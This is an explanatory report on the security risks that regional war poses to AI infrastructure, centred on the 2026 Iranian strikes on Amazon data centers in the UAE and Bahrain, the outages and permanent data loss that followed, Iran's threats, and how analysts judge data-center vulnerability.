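# Security Risks of Regional Conflict for AI Infrastructure

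## What is AI infrastructure, and why is so much of it exposed to war?

AI infrastructure is the physical equipment that artificial intelligence runs on: chips, the data centers that house them, electricity, cooling and network cables. It provides compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Much of this equipment is, or soon will be, in places a war could reach. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman) plan to build the largest cluster of AI data centers outside the United States and China. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand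 AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), this was the first time military action had disrupted the services of a major American technology company.

### Inside an AI data center

A data center is a large building full of servers, the computers that do work for other computers over a network. The servers sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. AI data centers differ from others mainly in their chips. AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Fast cables connect thousands of GPUs so they can work on one problem together. The American company Nvidia designs the leading GPUs.

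All this takes a lot of electricity in a small space. A rack for training AI models draws more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 10 for an ordinary rack, according to Informa Connect (2026). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and air cooling can't remove it from racks this dense, so operators pump liquid directly to the chips. The Dubai telecoms company du cools a cluster of about 4,000 GPUs this way, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). The cluster draws 5.1 megawatts. Across du's data centers, for every 100 watts that reach the computers, another 40 to 60 go to cooling and other overheads.

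The rest of the site keeps the chips powered, cool and connected. It includes transformers, backup generators, chillers (machines that cool the liquid or air), sometimes gas turbines, and fiber-optic cables to the wider network. Much of this equipment stands in the open, on the roof or in the yard, so an attacker can shut down a data center without hitting the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that knocking out some of the chillers could be enough.

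### Training and inference

Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, on thousands of chips over weeks or months. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. The chips constantly exchange results, so they work best close together, and a big training run needs one large site with a very large power supply. The site's location hardly matters because no user is waiting for a response. Thorpe (2026) found in *EMEA data centre mid-year 2026 report*, written for the property consultancy JLL, that training projects of 100 megawatts or more go wherever power is available.

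Inference is running the finished model for users. Each request uses relatively few chips, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. Distance matters here because every request has to travel to the data center and back. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Mumbai is roughly 2,000 kilometers from the Gulf and 13,000 from Virginia, the busiest data center hub in the United States, so a round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds to the Gulf and 130 to Virginia. Soliman gives 25–40 and 150–200 milliseconds for real networks, and treats the gap as a lasting advantage for the Gulf in serving South Asia and East Africa. That argument is convincing for voice calls or automated trading, but less so for a model that reasons for half a minute before it answers, because users wouldn't notice an extra tenth of a second.

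It is not settled whether training or inference will dominate. JLL expects inference to overtake training in 2027, according to DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that other researchers think the trend is unclear, since higher demand may lead companies to invest in training still larger models. The mix matters in a war because destroying a training site sets its owner back and wipes out a partly trained model, whereas destroying an inference site cuts off its users at once.

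### What a gigawatt means

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw rather than by their number of chips. At the ratio of du's cluster, a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) would power about 780,000 GPUs. A one-gigawatt site built today would hold fewer because newer chips each draw more power.

Soliman offers a rough scale. A 50-megawatt site may serve local businesses, a 500-megawatt campus can support cloud services and inference for a whole region, and a 5-gigawatt cluster starts to look like a strategic asset, able to train the most advanced models and host a country's essential digital services. A one-gigawatt site running at full power for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, and all its data centers together used about 3, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test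 yet* (2026). A one-gigawatt site would therefore use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do now, and a 5-gigawatt cluster would add about a quarter to the country's total use.

An AI data center costs $30 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt, by Soliman's figures. Construction costs in Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) suggest that about $11 billion of that pays for the data center itself in the UAE. Most of the rest goes on chips and other computing equipment, so a missile that reaches the server halls destroys far more value than one that wrecks only the building around them.

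### Cloud regions and availability zones

Most organisations rent their computing from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers worldwide. A hyperscaler divides its network into cloud regions, each a geographic area with a group of linked data centers. Each region contains several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers kept separate from the other zones, so that one can fail without disabling the rest.

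Suppose a bank in Dubai runs its payment system in the UAE region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It keeps the system in zone A and an up-to-date copy in zone B. When fire breaks out in zone A's power room, the system switches to zone B, a process called failover, and customers see a short delay at worst. If each zone is down one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will be down together only one day in a million.

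In a war, two zones can no longer be assumed to fail independently, because the same salvo can hit both. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* makes this point about the March strikes, which damaged two zones of AWS's UAE region. In September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there, EnterpriseAM reported.

### Two concentrations

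Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. This makes Taiwan the clearest chokepoint, meaning a place or supplier that is hard to replace because so much production or traffic passes through it. The Brookings researchers use Taiwan as a warning to governments that are now letting AI data centers concentrate abroad, though they grant that data centers are unlikely ever to become as concentrated as chipmaking. A war in the Gulf would take out data centers there, while a war over Taiwan would cut the supply of new chips to data centers everywhere, including any that owners were trying to rebuild.

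The Gulf's concentration is still largely a plan. The Middle East had about 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank's figures in Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*. The world total was about 60 in Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026), which makes the region's share 2 percent. Europe will also add more over the next two years, about 4 gigawatts against 2, if Knight Frank's forecasts hold. What puts the Gulf behind only the United States and China is the size of the AI campuses it has announced. A handful of names recur in those announcements:

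- G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company, founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it.
- Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, set up in 2025 to build data centers and develop models. It aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.
- MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, with stakes in the American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
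- The UAE-US AI Campus is the master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers, originally on a single 26-square-kilometer site near Abu Dhabi.
- Stargate UAE is the first phase of that campus, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

People often confuse capacity under construction with capacity that is only planned. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were nearly finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. Everything beyond the first gigawatt is only planned, and Emirati officials have been revising those plans since the war.

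### Why the Gulf

Low prices alone explain little of why data centers are built in the Gulf, though cheap energy is the reason cited most often. The six Gulf states hold about a fifth of the world's natural gas reserves and a third of its crude oil, according to the Middle East Institute, and the UAE has added nuclear and solar power. Electricity for data centers costs about 7 cents a kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 in Dubai, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). Over a year, that difference saves a 1-gigawatt site about $350 million, or about 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping it. Construction is also cheaper, at $9.20 a watt in the UAE against $12.06 in North America, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026). This saves nearly $3 billion a gigawatt, which is also a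 small part of the total cost.

Data center builders mainly want a gigawatt of power soon. In the United States, a new AI campus can wait years for a grid connection, and some states and counties have moved to halt new data centers. In the Gulf, a single government can settle energy policy, land, planning permission and finance together, as Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything* explains. In 2026 the UAE's state-backed energy companies arranged financing for a solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and they are building a gas plant of the same size specifically for data centers. The region also has plenty of land, much of it flat, empty desert. The Brookings researchers question this speed advantage, noting that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries do.

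State capital also draws AI infrastructure to the Gulf. Gulf states own four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds (government investment funds). These funds can wait decades for a return, and in many agreements with American companies the Gulf side finances the project, so the hyperscaler has much less to lose.

American pressure determined whose technology went into the data centers. Chinese companies were already in the market, and Huawei had opened an AI data center in Riyadh in 2023. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* observed just before the war that China's chips are less advanced, but that Beijing does not restrict their export tightly. Washington controlled the better chips and used them as leverage. G42 gave up its Chinese technology. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to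 The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A July 2026 rule lets G42 buy the chips without individual licenses until April 6, 2027. Saudi Arabia has a narrower license, which Washington can revoke.

That bargain tied the data centers to the United States in a region where Iran regards American assets as targets, a risk that few people discussed at the time. Stargate UAE is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

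### How much is there?

Figures for the region's data center capacity vary widely. Journalists most often quote JLL's figures of about 1 gigawatt in operation, 2.2 under construction and 12 planned. Data Centre Review's *EMEA data centre vacancy hits record low as AI demand outpaces supply* shows that these figures cover nine Middle Eastern cities at the end of 2025. JLL has since published a higher count for mid-2026. A report by the Gulf's data center association, obtained by Al Bayan in November 2026, covers only the six Gulf states.

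| Count | Area | Operating | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, end of 2025 (Data Centre Review) | Nine Middle Eastern cities | about 1 GW | 2.2 GW | 12 GW |
| JLL, mid-2026 (Thorpe) | Middle East | 1.6 GW | 2.6 GW | 13.8 GW |
| Gulf association, November 2026 (Al Bayan) | Six Gulf states | 1.06 GW | 1.19 GW | no figure |

Geography cannot explain all of the difference, because JLL counts 1.4 gigawatts under construction in Riyadh alone, while the association counts less than 0.5 gigawatts in all of Saudi Arabia. The two evidently disagree about when a project counts as under construction. The lower figure is safer for judging what a war could hit in the next year or two. The UAE leads in operating capacity, with 476 megawatts in 26 data centers, about 45 percent of the Gulf total.

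The planned column deserves even more caution. JLL expects capacity in the Middle East to quadruple by 2030, from 1.6 gigawatts to about 6.4. Projects already running or under construction would supply 4.2 of that, so the forecast implies that only about 2 of the 13.8 planned gigawatts will be ready by then. *AI boom redraws Europe's data centre map as power access overtakes location* (Obertelli, 2026) reports that the war has also led several operators to put off investment decisions, although JLL's researchers describe the projects as postponed, not abandoned.

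### What analysts fear

The Brookings paper, the start of a nine-month project partly funded by Google's charitable arm, describes three kinds of harm that could follow if an enemy sabotaged an overseas AI data center or broke into its systems. These include commercial losses, which extend well beyond the data center's owner to the customers whose business runs there. They also include advantages to a rival state, above all China, which could gain if the United States and its partners lost compute or if someone stole model weights. The researchers have not yet estimated how likely or severe each harm would be.

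The last is the failure of critical AI systems, meaning those whose loss would endanger lives, public services, the financial system or military operations. Abu Dhabi already offers health care services and license renewals through TAMM, an AI platform that G42 built with Microsoft and OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced AI models.

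## What happened to Gulf data centers in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior commanders. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces, and hit an Amazon data center within a day. The UAE took the heaviest fire. By September, Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at it, far more than at Israel, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

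### March 1 and 2

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1, what AWS called "objects" struck a building in one of the three availability zones of its UAE region. The AWS notice, quoted by 404 Media, also reported sparks and fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators. AWS expected to restore the connection within several hours.

Companies that run their products on AWS noticed the problem quickly. The database company MongoDB warned its customers about an hour and a quarter after the impact, according to the log in its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). The software company Red Hat followed a few minutes later, according to its *AWS Outage* (2026).

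The logs show that the failures from the three Amazon hits were spread over about a day, though news reports often date all three hits to March 1. At 02:17 UTC on March 2, MongoDB still knew of only one failed zone in the UAE. At 05:56, a zone in Bahrain began to fail, according to the copy of AWS's notices in Pingoru's *Multiple services — me-south-1* (2026). By 13:37, Red Hat listed two failed zones in the UAE. These are the times when services failed or companies noticed, so the strikes may have come somewhat earlier.

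For most of that day, AWS blamed the Bahrain failure on a "localized power issue." It did not attribute the damage to drones until 00:22 UTC on March 3, about 36 hours after the first impact. It said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down near a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting damaged some of them further.

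Iran very probably targeted Amazon's sites in the UAE, since drones directly hit two of them, in different zones, within about a day. The damage in Bahrain is weaker evidence of targeting because the drone missed the building, and Bahrain is a small country that also hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

### What stopped working

AWS reported errors in its rented servers, file storage and databases, and in the web console customers use to control them. In Bahrain, where only one zone had failed, the backup arrangements largely worked at first. AWS moved most services' traffic away from the damaged zone within a few hours, and customers could start replacement servers in the other two.

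In the UAE, two of the three zones were down. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two. At 13:37 UTC on March 2, Red Hat told customers to move their work to another zone in the UAE. About four hours later, it told them to restore from backups in another region, ideally in Europe.

In the UAE, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan reported significant outages, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Careem, an app that many residents use for taxis and food deliveries, went down. Businesses that already kept a working copy in another region fared much better, and MongoDB expected little or no impact on them.

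AWS had its console working again by March 3, though Red Hat noted that most of the underlying services were still offline. Customers could save and retrieve new files in the UAE, but older files were harder to retrieve, and AWS said full access would have to wait until it repaired the damaged infrastructure. It also limited how many new servers customers could start. The same day, AWS stopped posting updates on its public dashboard and began sending them privately to affected customers. For the next eight weeks, most of the public evidence about the outage comes from companies that had been running their products on the affected infrastructure.

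### Was this the first attack on a data center?

Physical attacks on data centers predate the 2026 Iran war, although CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) calls them "unique to 2026." Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion. Armed forces have also jammed and hacked each other's computer and communications systems for decades, as CNN notes.

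Soliman's narrower claim, that military action had never before disrupted the services of a major American technology company, is easier to defend. Such a company's customers in many countries share the same buildings, so a strike on one site can interrupt banks, taxis and government offices at once. Christian also calls the simultaneous loss of two zones in one cloud region unprecedented.

### Attacks on Iranian data centers

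About a week after the Amazon strikes, an American and Israeli missile strike hit the digital security center of Sepah Bank in Tehran. Asia Society says the reason was the bank's alleged ties to Iran's military. The damage is much harder to judge than in the Gulf, where AWS and its customers published notices hour by hour.

In August CNN reported that the United States had responded to Iran's attacks by attacking one of Iran's data centers, but CNN did not give the data center's name, its location or the date of the attack. The report may refer to the Sepah Bank strike or to a separate attack, so it would be unwise to count two. CNN's total of at least five data centers attacked by Iran and the United States is equally hard to check because CNN did not list them.

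### Two target lists

Iran published two lists of targets in March, and later reports often mix them up. The first names places, the second companies.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Earlier in March 2026 | March 31, 2026 |
| Contents | 29 technology sites in the region | 18 companies |
| Names reported | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir | Oracle, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, Tesla, Boeing, G42 |
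| Deadline | None reported | 8 p.m. on April 1 |

The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of potential targets on Telegram that included the offices of American technology companies in the Gulf, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). This appears to be the list of 29 sites that CNN attributes to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that carried out many of the strikes.

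The second list came from the Guards' own news outlet. According to Capacity, the Guards accused the 18 companies of helping to plan and monitor targets for American strikes. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center* (2026) reports that the Guards called the companies "legitimate military targets" and urged their employees and people living nearby to leave. Al Bawaba, Asia Society and W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) together name a dozen of the companies, but not Amazon. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, however, includes Amazon among the companies threatened that day. Whether or not Amazon was on the list, Iran struck a site linked to it in Bahrain the next day.

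### How AWS lost the Bahrain region

Conditions in AWS's Bahrain region had already begun to worsen by March 23, when an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that drone activity had disrupted it (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). The next day, AFP's journalists in Bahrain could not open the government's portal for online services. The main telecommunications company apologized to customers for a "technical problem." AFP did not establish that Amazon's trouble caused either failure, but the connection is plausible because more than 85 percent of the Bahraini government's computing work was in the cloud, according to a 2025 post on AWS's website.

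Amazon said a large number of customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world, and asked the rest to move. Its business customers passed on similar advice:

- By March 24 the search software company Elastic had detected a further disruption, with no date for a repair, as Elastic's *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026) shows.
- On March 26 the security company Palo Alto Networks advised customers to move to Europe or India, in Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access* (2026).
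- On April 1 MongoDB reported that its databases in Bahrain were not operating. Customers could no longer move them, back them up or restore them.

Also on April 1, Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's leading telecom operator, at Hamala. The site hosts AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba. Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed only that firefighters were putting out a fire at an unnamed company. The report that the strike damaged Amazon's operations comes from a single person who spoke to the Financial Times (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

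The Guards claimed the attack on April 2. They described it as one of several operations against seven sites linked to the United States and Israel, in retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's government media office called that report false the next day, China Daily reported. Without an independent damage assessment, the Oracle strike remains unconfirmed.

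AWS later said that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region out of service. It has never attributed the failure to a particular strike. The April 1 attack is the most obvious possible cause, but the late-March drones may have done part of the damage. On March 26, MongoDB told customers that they could not modify their databases in Bahrain and that the databases might not work normally.

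### How long the outages lasted

AWS's estimates grew longer each time it revised them.

| Posted (UTC for times) | Region | How long AWS expected recovery to take |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | UAE | Several hours |
| March 2, 09:03 | Bahrain | Many hours |
| March 2, 14:23 | Bahrain | At least a day |
| March 3, 00:22 | Both | "Prolonged" |
| April 30 | Both | Several months |
| September 15 | UAE | No date; an update "in the coming months" |
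| September 15 | Bahrain | No date; an update in early 2027 |

In its April 30 notices, copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, AWS said the UAE region could not reliably run customers' applications and the Bahrain region was unavailable. It also suspended the related charges. CNN mistook the date of the notices for the date of an attack and wrote that the Bahrain disruption began with an April 30 strike.

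Pages that track outages can also list an incident as resolved while the outage continues. Pingoru marked the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, but AWS said nine days later that the region was still down. MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on September 3 because it wanted to make its status page easier to use, and said in the same entry that the problem was continuing.

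In September, more than 130 AWS services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times. AWS had restored five in each country. These counts of services overstate how many businesses were still affected, since most customers had left by then.

### The July strike

A ceasefire in April halted the main fighting. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but it collapsed within days, and fighting intensified again in July. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

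CNN reports the strike as fact and cites satellite images that show extensive damage to the AWS facility. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed it when BTW Media examined the claim. The images alone don't prove the strike happened, because earlier attacks had already hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain. AWS's Bahrain region was already offline, so the missiles could not have caused a new outage, but they could have destroyed equipment from which AWS still hoped to recover data. AWS has not said whether they did.

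Iran presented the strike as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, W.Media reported. It also said on Telegram that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to CNN. Amazon declined to comment, but it shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. That contract does not show that any military work ran in Bahrain, and Iran's statement does not explain the strikes on the UAE.

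### Data that AWS could not recover

On September 15, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone that Iran hit first. Markovic (2026) calls this a permanent loss in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS did not publish how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

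AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand," in a notice reproduced in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). On March 2, AWS began urging customers there to copy their data elsewhere. On April 1, MongoDB told its own customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain. AWS said most customers copied their data out in the month between. Some of the rest may have been unable to, because certain banks, hospitals and government agencies must by law keep their data inside the country.

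In the UAE, customers who kept everything in the first zone had no such interval, because the fire broke out a day after the war began and the zone never came back online.

In March, AWS reported that the third UAE zone was operating normally, apart from some knock-on effects. In its September notice, AWS counted that zone among the "other affected" ones, where it was still trying to recover customers' resources. AWS has not publicly explained what changed, but the UAE region was in worse shape than a count of two damaged zones suggests.

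### Threats since April

Iran has since threatened much larger targets than the ones it hit. In April, military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if anyone damaged Iran's power infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported. The video of his statement showed satellite imagery of Stargate UAE.

Iran threatened the region's data centers again in October, as talks faltered. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would attack cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region if intense fighting resumed, Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported on October 11. According to Inc. Russia, he valued American technology infrastructure there at more than $2 trillion and said it was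 not yet on the target list. That seems to contradict the list of 29 sites from March, unless he meant the list for the next round of fighting.

The danger had spread beyond the states closest to Iran. That same weekend, projectiles hit a passenger terminal at Riyadh's international airport two days in a row, and the first attack killed 12 people. The Houthis, an Iran-backed armed group in Yemen, claimed both attacks. Much of the region's data center construction is in Riyadh.

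A week after Rezaei's warning, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament and its chief negotiator, extended the threat beyond data centers to the region's governments and funds. He warned them not to give finance, equity, land or energy to AI or data companies that aid attacks on Iran, or they would "face our enforcement," as quoted in AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*. He also announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" without explaining what it would do, according to Europa Press' *Irán advierte a los países de la región contra "dar recursos"* (2026).

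Rezaei returned to the subject in a CNN interview published on November 29. He said that if Washington resumed military action, Iran would strike the data centers that American companies are building in the region and set off "the greatest economic crisis of the century," one worse than 1929. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) also reports his remark that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." He named no site, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, about half a dozen analysts told CNN that a sustained campaign could do serious economic damage in the Gulf but would not bring down the American economy.

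It is unclear what would count as resuming the war. American forces have kept striking Iranian targets occasionally, in operations Washington calls limited or defensive. President Trump said in November that a return to war was "highly unlikely." But the American naval blockade continues, Tehran regards it as an act of war, and Rezaei says Iran is ready to break it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

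## How do analysts judge the vulnerability of a data center?

Risk analysts usually start from three questions that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick set out in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does? For a data center within reach of a war, the likelihood depends on whether anyone wants to attack it and has the weapons to do so, and on how exposed the site is, so Iran's threats alone don't show how much danger a given data center is in. The consequences depend on how much damage it takes to stop the data center, how fast it recovers, and what relies on it in the meantime.

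Scoring each part and multiplying the scores works tolerably for earthquakes, because where they strike doesn't depend on what is built there. But an attacker may pick a site because it is fragile or important, so the parts aren't independent. The analysts who wrote about the Gulf after the first strikes mostly avoid probabilities and argue from precedent and engineering. Each concentrates on some parts more than others.

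### Intent and means

Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of CSIS, writing before the war, judged intent by past behavior. Iran and its allies had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in earlier conflicts, so Yacoubian and Zabin warned that data centers, and the power plants and cables that serve them, could be the next targets. Their main precedent was the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi Aramco oil plants, which stopped nearly half of Saudi Arabia's production. Their prediction was good, but this method works only for an enemy with a record of attacks.

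Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie first considers how attractive a data center is as a target. In an interview posted on Dailymotion soon after the March strikes, he called data centers "soft targets" and said that one run by an American company is also a symbol of cooperation between the United States and the Gulf. He expects data centers to become more attractive targets as more of the economy relies on them.

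*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, offers three possible motives for the strikes, which may have worked together. Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and hurt the technology companies that the American stock market depends on. It may have hoped to damage military computing, or to learn from the effects whether the sites hosted any. It may also have wanted ordinary people in the Gulf to feel the war. RUSI's researchers think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the data centers did any military work. If they are right, a Gulf campus would gain little safety by turning away military customers, since the economic and psychological motives apply to any American-branded site.

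An attacker's intent also seems to vary with the host country. Joseph Farsakh, in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, observes that Iran hit the UAE, which has close security ties with Israel, harder than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which kept more distance. That is plausible for the war as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about data centers. Amazon's two Gulf cloud regions were in the UAE and Bahrain, so Iran had none to hit in Qatar or Kuwait.

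In *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute, Yasir Atalan worries most about attacks by cheap drones, which are easy to produce and available to armed groups as well as states. A lasting peace with Tehran would therefore reduce the threat to a Gulf data center but not end it.

### Exposure

A large data center campus can't be hidden or moved. The economics of AI push builders to put power, cooling and fiber on one site. Jesse Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that this concentration lets a single strike destroy costly hardware and cut off public services at once. He asks whether the air defenses that guard the Gulf's refineries and desalination plants also cover its data centers, or whether governments still treat data centers as commercial real estate.

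Atalan notes that AWS's data centers have spare power, water and network connections, but that their physical security is mainly meant to keep intruders out. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that includes the UAE and Qatar, also did not cover the physical defense of the buildings that would house the chips, according to Scroll.in. Zabin concludes there that government and industry "prioritised expansion over kinetic risk mitigation."

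These critics overlook one advantage of concentration. Soliman points out that a few small sites are easier to defend than a whole country. A single campus is a large target, but defenders can focus on guarding it.

### How little damage is enough

A data center stops working if it loses power, cooling, its network connection or a building that staff can safely enter, even if every chip is intact.

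Batteries and generators cover a failure of the public grid. They don't help if the damage is inside the site, or if firefighters must cut all power before they can work safely, as happened in the UAE. Data centers are even more vulnerable to a loss of cooling, because servers must then shut down before they overheat. Densely packed AI racks overheat within minutes.

Water from firefighting runs into rooms that the fire never reached, and smoke leaves a residue that corrodes metal. Equipment that looks unharmed may need drying, cleaning and testing before it can be switched on safely. Structural damage can keep technicians out until engineers have checked the building. AWS's account of the damage, quoted by Markovic, does not mention destroyed servers. The clearest evidence that indirect damage can cause an outage comes from Bahrain, where a drone missed the building but still took a zone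 offline.

Marks disagrees with Winter-Levy about how unusual this vulnerability is. He thinks data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than refineries, which Gulf states have defended for decades. He is probably right about the chance of a hit. Winter-Levy's point is about what happens after a hit, when data centers are easier to knock out because their computers fail as soon as any one of their support systems does. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a line contrasting a $20 billion facility with a $5,000 drone that could take it out. The drone might close the facility for a while, but it would not destroy $20 billion worth of equipment.

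### Recovery

According to Marks, the Aramco attack showed both that a strike could cut oil output by 5.7 million barrels a day in a single morning and that the company could contain the damage with spare capacity and reserves. An oil producer can sell stored oil while it repairs a plant. A data center operator can't store unused computing time, so its only reserve is spare machines somewhere else.

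Customers and sites recover at different speeds. Customers recover once their work runs elsewhere, and most AWS customers did this within weeks. The research firm DC Byte found in mid-March that major workloads had already moved, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). A site recovers only when its owner replaces the equipment. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS said it had exhausted every option for restoring the data left in Bahrain. More than six months after the first strike, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE.

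Customers of a gigawatt AI campus would have a harder time moving their work elsewhere than customers of a few cloud data centers. Those data centers are a small part of Amazon's worldwide network, so it could absorb their work. A gigawatt campus would hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and no company keeps that many idle. Axios reports that the Pentagon and other security agencies also have little spare computing capacity to replace what they lose in wartime. According to Semafor, G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, but this would help only to the extent that G42 could interrupt the work already running there.

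### What depends on the site

Marks gives the most detail on this part, using the example of TAMM, Abu Dhabi's AI platform for government services. TAMM offers 950 services to 2.5 million residents, handles more than 10 million transactions a year, and has cut offline dealings with the government by 90 percent. The more successful such a platform is, the fewer staff and service counters remain to take over when it fails.

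A campus used mainly for training would matter less day to day, and its owner would keep most of the training progress if it stored copies of the model elsewhere.

Analysts also need to know which services depend on a data center, and most governments could not work this out even for their own services. RUSI's researchers say that few states know which critical services rely on which cloud data centers, or where those buildings are. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or where they keep each customer's data, so outsiders who can count a building's chillers in a satellite photograph still can't tell whether it holds a hospital's records.

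### Infrastructure that the whole world depends on

Dependence can also cross borders. In *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, a *Risk Analysis* article from a few months before the war, Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London and Henry Willis of RAND, an American research organization, point out that governments list the infrastructure critical to their own countries, but nobody keeps a list for the world (Kallenborn and Willis, 2025). They define the category and work out what follows from it, without collecting new data. A 2024 search of the scholarly literature found only ten uses of the term "globally critical infrastructure", just one of them in their sense.

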